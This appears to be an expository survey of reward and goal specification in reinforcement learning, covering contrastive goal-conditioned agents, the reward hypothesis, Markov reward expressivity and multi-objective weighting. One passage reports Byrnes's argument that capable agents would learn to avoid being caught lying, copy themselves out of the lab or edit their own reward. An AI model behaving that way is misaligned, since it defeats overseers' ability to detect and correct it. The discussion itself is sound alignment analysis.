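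Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that g makes up a tenth of the negative goals. Action A takes the agent to the goal in three steps, and the agent stays there. Its discounted probability is 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.81, which gives a score of log(0.81/0.1) = 2.09. Action B has a 70% chance of taking the agent to the goal in one step, where it stays, and a 30% chance that it never arrives. Its probability is 0.70 and its score is 1.95. Action C takes the agent through the goal on the next step, and the agent never returns, so the probability is 0.10 and the score is 0. The policy, a third network, learns to choose high-scoring actions, so it would choose A here.

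The discounted probability is also the return an agent would get if its reward at each step were (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal. Contrastive learning is therefore not a counterexample to the reward hypothesis, but nobody has to write this reward, and the program never computes it.

Unlike a shaped reward, this method doesn't require the designer to write terms for partial progress. It also removes the distance measure and tolerance that hindsight replay uses in training, because a state counts as a positive goal simply by coming later in the record. Someone still chooses γ, the goals the agent practises on and the parts of the state that make up a goal. In one maze task, for example, Eysenbach and colleagues used only the robot's position on the floor. Measuring success still requires a test of whether the agent reached the goal, and designers of many newer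 agents, such as the robot arms in *ACDC* (2026), also choose such a test for training. The method applies only to tasks with a state to reach, which excludes delivering as many packages as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how to extend it to other tasks.

The theory behind the policy is less complete than the derivation of the score. Because the records come from an agent that pursued many different goals, the score reflects how often the agent reached g while pursuing all of them, which may be much less often than if it had been trying to reach g. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the policy still improves, up to a small error, but the proof requires a finite set of states and actions, a perfect classifier and a filter. The filter discards a record if the agent would have been much more or less likely to behave that way when pursuing the goal it actually reached. The filter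 could hurt performance in their experiments, so they left it out.

The method still did well in simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues compared it with hindsight replay, imitation of relabelled attempts, and a model that predicts the distribution of future states. When the agents received coordinates, only contrastive learning solved the hardest task, moving an object between bins with a robot arm. The predictive model did better in a maze where the goal was only a position on the floor. When the agents received camera images instead, contrastive learning succeeded less than half the time on the bin task and a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either. In a further pushing test, where the camera moved with the robot's hand, the success rate was about 35%, less than half the rate with a fixed camera.

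### Exploration with one hard goal

An agent can learn only from records that contain something useful, and the 2017 pick-and-place records contained nothing useful until the arm started with the box in its grip. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) tested contrastive learning on four tasks that are almost impossible to solve by luck. In three of them, a simulated arm must put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg into a hole, and in the fourth, the agent must find its way through a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or in 400,000 episodes of the maze.

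Liu and colleagues changed the algorithm very little. The agent collects all its data while pursuing the one hard goal that the designer cares about, and nobody supplies easier goals for practice. The policy still trains on many goals, taken from states in the buffer. On average over five runs, the first success came after 3,197 episodes for the lid, 9,329 for the block, 15,895 for the peg and 11,724 for the maze. In all four tasks, this agent had considerably higher success rates than a contrastive agent that practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. But Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that agents using hindsight replay learned faster when the goals varied, so the advantage of a single goal may be specific to contrastive learning or to these tasks.

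Well before their first success, the arms learned to move the hand, then push the object, then pick it up. The runs also arrived at different solutions that nobody had rewarded or demonstrated. In one, the arm pressed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. In another, it lifted the block and dropped it gently.

Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly and say they cannot explain why it works, but their ablations give some hints. The policy did worse when they trained it only on the hard goal, so its success does not come from specialising in that goal. Exploring with one goal stopped being effective when they replaced the inner product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together, which suggests that the separate representations of actions and goals are important. A hard goal does not make an agent explore everywhere.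 When they set an unreachable goal in one maze, the agent headed towards it, got stuck and left a fair number of states unvisited.

Liu and colleagues also compared their agent with one trained by soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for maximising reward, on the dense rewards that come with the arm tasks. The soft actor-critic agent rarely reached the goal, although its reward rose during training. This could be another case of a reward that favours something other than the task. But the researchers note that earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards, so the cause may be the choice of algorithm or its settings.

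### Deeper networks

Contrastive learning spares designers work and might also make it possible to train larger networks. Agents that work from coordinates have typically used networks with only two to five layers. A sparse reward gives a network very little information to learn from, whereas a contrastive agent has a classification problem to learn from at every step it records. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, therefore tried much deeper networks on ten simulated tasks. They used residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so that each block only has to learn a correction.

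Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the score was the number of steps the agent spent near its goal. The table gives the average scores for seven of the tasks. The ant is a four-legged robot, and the humanoid walks on two legs.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, moving an object between bins | 38 | 219 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 |
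| Humanoid, open floor | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest gains that Wang and colleagues emphasise, of up to 50 times, come from tasks where the shallow network hardly ever reached the goal. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid with a 64-layer network still spent only 16% of the episode near its goal, although it needed some of the remaining time to get there. The gains on open floor and in the ant's big maze are more impressive because the final scores are also high.

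Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising steadily. With four layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. With 256 layers it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze. Performance in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, but training at that depth took 134 hours, about eight times as long as with 64 layers.

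Wang and colleagues compared how networks of different depths scored positions in a maze where the ant must first move away from its goal. The four-layer network gave high scores to positions that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. A designer who bases the reward on straight-line distance makes the same error. The 64-layer network's scores followed the path around the wall. To avoid the error, the network therefore needed the capacity to represent the maze as well as experience to learn from.

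Better exploration could also explain the gains, since a deeper network may reach more useful states. To separate the effect of exploration from that of learning, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. A deep network therefore learns more from good data, but it cannot make up for data that leaves out too much of the environment.

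The benefits of depth appear to depend on the contrastive objective. Soft actor-critic, with or without hindsight relabelling, did not improve beyond four layers. The deep contrastive agent outperformed the alternatives on eight of the ten tasks, and soft actor-critic was competitive on the other two, both humanoid mazes. The contrastive agent's advantage is less clear in computing time. On the humanoid task with an open floor, the 64-layer agent took 11 hours to train and needed more than six to overtake soft actor-critic, which had finished in half an hour. On seven of the ten tasks, however, the deep agent overtook soft actor-critic's final score in less time than soft actor-critic took to reach it.

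The gains mostly disappeared when the agent had to learn from a fixed dataset. Going from 4 to 64 layers made contrastive learning much worse in two of three such tests and slightly better in the third. This is a problem for anyone hoping to train a robot from existing logs, though shallower contrastive networks can do well on such data. Eysenbach and colleagues had combined contrastive learning with imitation of the recorded actions, and their method outperformed the others on five of six maze datasets.

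All ten of Wang and colleagues' tasks gave the agent coordinates instead of camera images, and newer extensions have also relied on simulation. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) argue that a distant goal is an uninformative input early in training, so they give the policy a direction towards a state the agent has already visited. They report better results than standard contrastive learning on most measures across nine environments, but the method failed on a task in which a simulated ant has to move a ball. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found that deep contrastive agents often reached the goal and then fell, so they modified the training for tasks in which a fall or collision ends the episode.

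## The case that one scalar reward is enough

Contrastive agents maximise the discounted probability of being at the goal, a reward that nobody wrote. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis implies that every goal corresponds to a reward in this way. He proposes that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, one fixed reward function could express the same thing as a goal that changes during an episode, though the changing goal may be a convenient notation.

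David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021), arguing that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". In one of their examples, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them and remember where they are, so it needs no separate objective for perception, planning or memory. Such a squirrel takes up and drops many subgoals in a day without anyone giving it a rule for switching between them. Their claim about which abilities a reward will produce is hard to test, whereas mathematicians can work on Sutton's older hypothesis about which purposes a reward can represent.

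### Putting the goal into the state

Consider a goal-conditioned agent with a switching rule. At each step it observes the state s and the active goal g, and r_g is the reward function for that goal. Let ρ(g′ | g, s′) be the probability that the rule makes g′ the next goal, given that the present goal is g and the environment has just moved to s′. Now treat the pair (s, g) as one larger state. It changes according to

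P(s′, g′ | s, g, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · ρ(g′ | g, s′)

and each step earns

R(s, g, a, s′) = r_g(s, a, s′)

The next pair (s′, g′) and the expected reward depend only on the current pair (s, g) and the action, which is all that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem requires. R is a single, fixed reward function that takes the goal as an input, and the policy is still π(a | s, g). In the standard set-up, where the goal lasts for the whole episode, ρ gives probability 1 to g′ = g.

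If the switching rule uses other information, such as the time of day, the designer adds that to the state as well. An operator who changes the goal by hand becomes part of the environment, and ρ describes how likely she is to do so. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that no scalar reward can represent the goals of living things, but they accept that the state can include weights that vary with context.

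The conversion adds an exchange rate between goals, which the designer has to choose because the return sums rewards earned under different goals. Suppose Juliani's drone earns 1 per delivery under its delivery goal and 0.1 per percentage point of charge under its charging goal, which becomes active below 30%. A full recharge from 29% then earns 7.1, slightly more than seven deliveries, while a recharge from 35% earns nothing. A drone that passes the station at 35% therefore has a reason to fly on and return once its charge is below 30%. An agent that cared only about its current goal would have no such reason to influence when the goal changes.

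### Paying the drone only for deliveries

A supporter of scalar rewards would drop the charging goal. Juliani conceded that a reward for deliveries is sufficient in principle, and an example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a full battery lasts 40 moves, the station refills it at once, and the drone makes one delivery every five moves, as it did without a battery. If it never recharges, it crashes after 8 deliveries. If it recharges twice, each detour takes at most eight moves there and eight back, which leaves at least 68 of the 100 steps for about 13 deliveries. The drone therefore earns more by recharging, even without a bonus for it, and earns nothing by hovering at the station.

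The single reward also handles a case that the 30% threshold gets wrong. With five steps left and the battery at 29%, the drone has enough charge to finish, but the threshold rule sends it to the station. A drone that maximises deliveries and can see how many steps remain would make one more delivery. The threshold is a designer's guess at when recharging is worthwhile, which the agent could have calculated.

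But the calculation depends on the discount factor. Suppose the drone is eight moves from the station with exactly eight moves of charge. If it carries on, it makes one delivery at the fifth step and then crashes. With γ = 0.9, that delivery counts 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If it recharges and flies back, the next delivery comes at step 21 and counts 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. Even an endless series of deliveries from then on, one every five steps, adds up to only 0.30, so crashing gives the higher return. With γ = 0.99, the first two deliveries after recharging are worth 1.60, against 0.96 for carrying on. The deliveries-only reward therefore expresses the operator's wish when γ = 0.99 but not when γ = 0.9.

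*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using a reward to define a task and using it to leave a trail of "bread crumbs" that helps the agent learn the task. The case for one scalar reward concerns how the task is defined. But Juliani introduced his bonus to help the agent learn, and the arithmetic above does not make a distant benefit easier to discover.

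### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give exact conditions under which a reward can define a purpose. They represent a purpose as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. The conditions specify when maximising a Markov reward, one that depends only on the most recent step, ranks policies in the same way as those preferences.

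Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

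Anyone whose preferences meet these four conditions acts as if she gave each history a number, its utility, and maximised the expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility it brings. For example, a step that raises the utility of the history from 12 to 13 has a reward of 1. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, so computing it could require a complete memory.

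Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step. Suppose a delivery firm has even chances of a good day, with twenty deliveries, and a bad day, with five, and a ten-minute wait must come before one of the two. If the firm does not discount the future, the axiom requires it not to care which day the wait precedes, because the chance of waiting is one in two and the deliveries are the same either way. If the firm does discount, it will mind a wait before the good day more. The axiom fixes how much more by requiring the wait to multiply the difference in value between the two days by γ, a factor that can depend on the delaying step. A manager who thinks a bad day is easier to bear after a rest violates the axiom, because for her the value of the day depends on what came before it.

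Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfying all five axioms always have a matching Markov reward and discount, and that no others do. The utility u of a step t followed by a history h then has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) treats the theorem as a warning. A designer who writes down a Markov reward commits to all five axioms, whether or not they suit the purpose. Completeness, for instance, requires a common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. A designer can reasonably refuse to rank such things, but the agent still has to act, so it will follow whatever ranking the reward numbers happen to imply.

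### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues had already found simple tasks outside these limits. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are going left, right, up or down forever, and no Markov reward ranks all four above every other policy.

A smaller case shows why. An agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and has two actions, 1 and 2. It should use each action in exactly one of the states, and it doesn't matter which. Since its actions don't affect where it goes, the value of a policy is the value of its action in the first state plus the value of its action in the second. Write V₁₂ for the value of using action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. Then

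V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

because both sides add up the same four quantities. The two acceptable policies therefore cannot both be worth more than the two unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues tested whether such cases are rare by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in environments with a handful of states. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and sets of less similar policies were less likely to have one. Random sets are a poor sample of what people want, so the experiment shows only that the failures also occur outside contrived examples.

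Adding memory to the state fixes these cases. If the grid agent's state includes the direction of its first move, a reward of 1 for each later move in that direction makes all four policies optimal. The stored direction is a goal signal that the agent sets for itself, and adding it to the state is the same method as before. Sutton's hypothesis still stands if designers may add to the state whatever the purpose depends on.

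Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, set a stricter standard by requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. A reward can always make a single policy optimal if that policy picks one definite action in each state, but they consider this result trivial. They argue that training on a hard problem rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones correctly. This is a reasonable requirement for robots, but a designer who can find the optimum in a small problem does not need it.

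By this standard, combining several rewards into one works only when a fixed weighted sum gives the intended ranking. That excludes lexicographic orderings, which put one objective strictly before another. This limit is one reason for the interest in vector rewards, which can pick out any set of deterministic policies, according to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023). Fixed goal weights have the same limit because they also produce a weighted sum. Changing the weights adds expressive power only through the information that the switching rule uses.

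Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model such caution by applying a function with diminishing gains to the total. With the square root, for example, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation across all possible sequences of states and actions when γ is at least 0.5. The proof does not rule out including the running total in the state. The reward at each step can then be the increase in the square root of the total, so the first 5 points add 2.24 and the next 5 only 0.93. This works for any caution that a utility function can describe. But some people's attitudes to risk, which Maurice Allais described in 1953,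 violate independence, and no utility function can describe them.

Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks, which they call modal, is harder to express with a scalar reward. These tasks concern what the agent could do, even if it never does it. An example is "You should always be able to return to the start." In any one environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent cannot return and penalise them, but no single reward function expresses the instruction in every environment. Writing the list requires the knowledge of the environment that reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary. Goal-conditioned agents may have an advantage here, since an agent trained to reach many states also learns to estimate whether it can reach the start from its current state. A designer could include that estimate in the reward, but any errors in it would affect the reward too.

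### Goals that need a coin toss

Memory does not help with every constraint. In 2020 Csaba Szepesvári pointed out that the goal of maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit cannot, in general, be expressed with a single reward. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses left or right twice.

| Choices | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
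| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

The agent should maximise the main reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above. Among fixed sequences, only choosing right twice meets this constraint, and it earns a main reward of 0. If the agent instead tosses a coin to decide between left twice and right twice, the second reward averages 0 and the main reward averages ½, so the best policy is random.

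If a designer tries to express this with one reward, the main one plus λ times the second, two lefts earn 1 − λ and two rights earn λ. When λ is below ½, the agent does best by always going left, which breaks the limit. When λ is above ½, it does best by always going right. At exactly ½ the coin toss is optimal, but so is always going left, so the reward gives the agent no reason to respect the limit. This is a general feature of scalar rewards, since every standard reinforcement learning problem has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan note.

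Bowling and colleagues accept the example but argue that the problem is the goal, which violates independence. Because the limit applies to an average, mixing in a safe option can make a forbidden one permissible, reversing a preference. It is debatable whether this makes the goal irrational. Hamidi and Deacon describe an animal that gathers food within a "survival budget" of risk and may do best to forage only half the time. A safety regulator who caps the average rate of accidents is not obviously irrational either. Many practical limits are easier to handle, though. If a drone may make only so much noise each day, its state can include the noise it has made so far, and it can respect the cap without randomizing. The objection applies to limits on expected values, which an agent cannot check from its own record.

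### Expressible and easy to write

Even if a suitable reward exists, an agent's designer still has to find it. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study submitted a faulty reward, although a simple sparse one expressed the task.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow from linguistics the distinction between a goal's syntax and its semantics. The syntax is the goal's written form, such as the numbers in a reward function. The semantics is what that form refers to, which they take to be a preference ordering over policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they rank policies identically. The theorems on expressivity compare which preference orderings different goal languages can express. Abel and Ho rate eight of the eleven languages in their table as able to express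 more than a Markov reward.

Two forms with the same meaning can also differ in how easily people use them. In Abel and Ho's example, "cook at home more" is a better starting point for planning than "eat out less", because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of every restaurant to avoid. A small change in form can also alter the meaning without anyone noticing. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If she doesn't also penalise herself for slower days, she makes the same mistake that kept OpenAI's boat circling in its lagoon, and she earns the most reward by alternating between slowing down and improving.

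Goal signals and scalar rewards can largely express the same preferences. In the drone example, the pair of goals with a threshold and the single reward on the enlarged state can rank policies in the same way, though a designer may find either one easier to get right. With the single reward, the designer doesn't have to choose a threshold but does have to get the discount factor right. A goal signal is more natural for an operator who changes her mind for reasons outside the grid, because a scalar reward would require assigning a value to every instruction she might give.

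Abel and colleagues present an efficient algorithm for writing the reward. It takes a set of acceptable policies and returns a reward that matches them, or reports that none exists. They tried it on a textbook grid with a flag to reach, a fire to avoid and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire, and an agent trained on the constructed reward quickly learned one of them. The usual reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, favoured slightly different behaviour. But the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment and a list of the policies the designer would accept, and a designer who has both would learn little from training an agent. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

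### Rewards that adapt to a user

In the later *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that AI agents will learn mainly from their own experience and less from human text. They want rewards to come from measurable events in the world, and they accept that no fixed formula will suit everyone. They therefore propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with its user and surroundings and outputs one reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust the network over time and correct its mistakes. This is the goal-in-the-state construction on a large scale, with the user's request as g and the network as a learned version of r_g.

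The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make such agents care about human welfare. His central objection is that a clever way of choosing among the reward functions the network can represent, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit", does not help if all of them lead a capable agent to behave dangerously.

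Byrnes thinks the whole set is bad. A reward that depends on what an observer can see penalises lying and getting caught lying in the same way, so he expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. He also doubts that users could correct the reward in time, because feedback arrives after the agent has acted. That is too late if the agent has already copied itself out of the lab or edited its own reward function.

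Silver and Sutton's best answer is that rewards need not be perfect at the start if people can notice problems and adjust. Designers already work this way, and it is reasonable when errors are visible and reversible, as when a fitness assistant recommends too many steps. Byrnes himself expects even a good design to have some settings that only trial and error could determine. His claim that every available reward is bad is far from established, because it rests on argument about agents more capable than those in any experiment described so far. It is harder to dispute that adjusting a reward helps only if a good one is available. Letting a user change the goal likewise helps only if the goal space contains a goal that is safe to pursue.

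## The case for keeping objectives separate and changing their weights

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to *Reward Is Enough* with *Scalar reward is not enough*. They agree that reward can drive learning but argue that it should have a separate number for each objective. For a self-driving car, these numbers might measure travel time, energy use and harm to people. The agent learns about every objective, and people set the priorities afterwards and can change them. Researchers call this approach multi-objective reinforcement learning.

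Part of the argument is biological. Animals seek food, water and company and avoid pain, and Vamplew and colleagues find no signal in the brain that could serve as one reward for all of these. A region at the front of the brain may convert different rewards to a common scale, but the conversion varies, giving food a higher value when the animal is hungry. A defender of scalar rewards can again answer that the state can include hunger. Vamplew and colleagues also concede that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives, since evolution selected only for reproduction and produced animals with many drives, but they consider it more practical to build the objectives in. Their case therefore depends mostly on what separate objectives allow designers and users to do.

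### Rewards as vectors

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a reservoir that generates power, irrigates farms and can flood a town. Engineers usually set a reward for power, a penalty for each step in which farmers lack water and a large penalty for a flood, then tune these numbers by trial and error. In doing so, they decide how much flood risk a given amount of power is worth, which Hayes and colleagues think the government should decide. The engineers are also partly guessing, because doubling the reward for power does not necessarily double the power generated.

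Two studies examined control of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. In 2012, researchers trained a controller on one reward that covered both aims and got acceptable results. A year later, researchers tried several ways of combining the aims and found some better policies. The original designers had stopped adjusting once the behaviour was good enough.

In the multi-objective version, the reward at each step is a vector, **r**, with one entry per objective. The expected return of a policy π is then a vector too:

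V(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. There are usually many such policies, and choosing among them requires a utility function u, which turns the vector into a single number. The simplest is a weighted sum. Designers can make this choice after training, so a local council could compare what several reservoir policies achieve before choosing one.

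### Three policies and two ways to score them

Suppose a drone serves a northern and a southern district and has time for ten deliveries a day. Policy A makes all ten in the north and returns (10, 0). Policy B makes all ten in the south and returns (0, 10). Policy C makes four in each district and uses the time for the other two to fly between them, so it returns (4, 4). None of the three dominates another.

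If the north has a weight of w and the south a weight of 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, then A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w) and C scores 4. At least one of A and B always scores 5 or more, so no weighting selects C. On a graph of the two returns, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a point below that line never has the highest weighted sum.

An operator who favours a different district each day gets A one day and B the next. Deliveries then average (5, 5), which is better than C for both districts, but each day one district gets nothing. Suppose she scores the service by u, the number of deliveries to the district that gets fewer. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying such a function. She can average the returns and score the average, u(E[returns]), or score each day's returns and average the scores, E[u(returns)].

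| Policy | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A every day | 0 | 0 |
| B every day | 0 | 0 |
| A and B on alternate days | 5 | 0 |
| C every day | 4 | 4 |

Scoring the average outcome makes sense if the drone carries parcels that can wait a day, but if it carries hot meals, the operator should score each outcome separately and then average the scores. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a patient who undergoes a treatment only once and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. The two methods always agree when u is a weighted sum, so the distinction doesn't arise in ordinary reinforcement learning.

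Changing the weights between days is therefore enough if only the average matters. Hayes and colleagues cite a 2009 result that randomly mixing policies, each of which is best under some weighted sum, can serve any utility function that rises with every objective. But no mixture of A and B serves both districts on the same day, so the weights have to change during the day. A rule that gives the north all the weight until the fourth delivery, and the south all the weight after that, produces C. The rule has to count deliveries because the value of the next one depends on those the drone has already made, although many standard algorithms assume that it doesn't.

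A single reward can also select C if the state includes the two counts. If the drone earns 1 whenever the smaller count rises, C earns 4, while A and B earn nothing. But no single reward can rank a random choice between A and B above both of them, as in Bowling and colleagues' coin-toss example. In this example, separate objectives can therefore express more than a single reward only if the operator scores the average.

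### Agents that take the weights as input

A designer can store a separate policy for each likely set of weights or train one network for all of them. The network estimates Q(s, a, w), a vector of the expected returns on each objective if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for weights w. As in direct future prediction, the agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum, w·Q(s, a, w). Hayes and colleagues also count the value functions of Schaul and colleagues as a special case, in which each goal is an objective and the weights select one goal at a time.

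Like the Doom agent, an agent with separate objectives learns about those that don't currently matter. Suppose the weights are one half each, so a delivery in either district earns ½. An agent that records only this reward can't tell northern deliveries from southern ones. If the operator then gives the north all the weight, the old rewards don't show which trips were worth making. An agent that recorded (1, 0) for the north and (0, 1) for the south can recompute the value of every past trip. Vamplew and colleagues say that such an agent can adapt to new priorities almost immediately.

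Researchers have worked on changing weights for two decades. In 2005, Natarajan and Tadepalli proposed that an agent keep a small collection of policies, pick the best one whenever the weights change, and improve it from there. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Complex Domains*, objected that a fixed weighted sum "freezes" the trade-off between objectives. Their simulated rovers earn a reward only when several reach the same point of interest together, so each rover switches between heading for a point and heading for another rover, depending on which is more likely to raise the team's reward in its current state. In 2019, Abels, Roijers and colleagues applied changing weights to deep reinforcement learning, and Vamplew and colleagues cite that work in support of rapid adaptation.

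### Learning when to change the weights

In most of this research, a person or a hand-written rule supplies the weights. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to supply them. They call the network's output an emotional preference because emotions such as fear change what a person prioritizes, but they do not claim that the agent feels anything.

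The main test is a game on a three-by-three grid with a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. The agent starts with six units of energy and spends one on every action. Each fruit earns 5 achievement points. Collecting a battery restores the agent's energy and earns energy points, and the agent loses one energy point for each unit it spends. The game ends when the agent asks for help or runs out of energy. If it runs out, it loses 10 achievement points.

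Liu and colleagues first trained a controller to play under any weighting of achievement and energy, then froze it. A second network sets the weights before every action, based on the state. Its only reward is 1 for each step the agent survives. The table gives averages over 200,000 games.

| How the weights are set | Steps survived | Fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| By the second network | 14.97 | 1.37 |
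| All on energy while batteries remain, then all on achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Half each throughout, the best fixed weights for survival | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Mostly on energy at three units or fewer, otherwise mostly on achievement | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| No weights, with an agent trained directly on survival | 16.00 | 0.09 |

Changing the weights helped only when the rule for changing them was good. The rule that reacts to low energy, much like Juliani's 30% threshold, did worse than equal fixed weights on both measures. The rule based on remaining batteries came within half a step of the second network, which had learned a similar pattern. In 93% of the states where the network put nearly all the weight on achievement, no batteries were left.

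The agent trained directly on survival lasted longest. Survival was also the second network's only reward, so this result favours a single reward when survival is the goal. The direct agent collected almost no fruit, but it was not rewarded for collecting any. In a harder version of the game, with danger zones and a third objective for safety, the direct agent again lasted longer, 16.26 steps against 14.81.

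Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the frozen controller, because the second network can choose only among behaviours that the controller has learned. They prove that the loss disappears if, in every state, some weighting leads the controller to take the best action. They also derive a general limit on the loss:

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × mismatch × best possible value

The mismatch measures how far the available actions are from the best one in the worst state. If every policy picks a single action in each state, the mismatch is either 0 or 2. With γ = 0.9, a mismatch of 2 limits the loss to 18 times the best possible value. But survival rewards are never negative, so the loss can't exceed the best possible value, and the formula adds little unless the mismatch is 0.

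### Strict priorities

A designer may want safety to come first, so that no gain in speed justifies any added risk. A lexicographic reward expresses this as a vector whose entries the agent compares in order, looking at the second only if the first are equal. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has four steps to take, some of them with a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting point, the route with more reward is riskier, so the agent takes the other. From another, both routes are equally risky, so it takes the one with more reward.

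No single number can reproduce this ordering if the probability of staying safe, p, can take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose f(p, r) were such a number, where r is the reward. For every p, f(p, 1) must be greater than f(p, 0), which leaves an interval between them. The intervals for different values of p cannot overlap, because a safer option always ranks higher. Every interval contains a rational number, so each p would have a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rational numbers.

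In a particular environment, a large penalty may still be enough. If any two policies that differ in safety differ by at least 0.01, and no two differ in reward by more than 100, a weight above 10,000 on safety always ranks the safer policy higher. But the designer has to know those figures, and the same weight may fail in another environment.

A lexicographic ordering keeps three of the four conditions that Bowling and colleagues took from von Neumann and Morgenstern, but gives up continuity. If any chance of disaster is worse than every safe outcome, no gamble between a good outcome and a disaster is exactly as good as a mediocre outcome. Hausner showed in 1954 that anyone who meets the other three conditions acts as if comparing vectors of expected utilities one component at a time, in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to sequences of events, where vector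 rewards add up over time much as scalar rewards do.

Strict priority is difficult to apply when every useful action carries some risk. If safety ranks above speed, a car's best policy is usually to stay parked, because speed matters only when two policies are equally safe, and learned risk estimates are almost never exactly equal. In 2015, Wray and colleagues developed a method that gives each objective some slack, so the agent can accept a slightly worse result on one objective to improve the next. The designer then has to decide how much safety the agent may give up.

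### Objectives with different discount factors

Sometimes the weights have to change even when the agent's preferences stay the same. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that can either work or play each day. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3. The agent discounts play by a factor of 0.5 per day and work by 0.9, and it adds the two values together.

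| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
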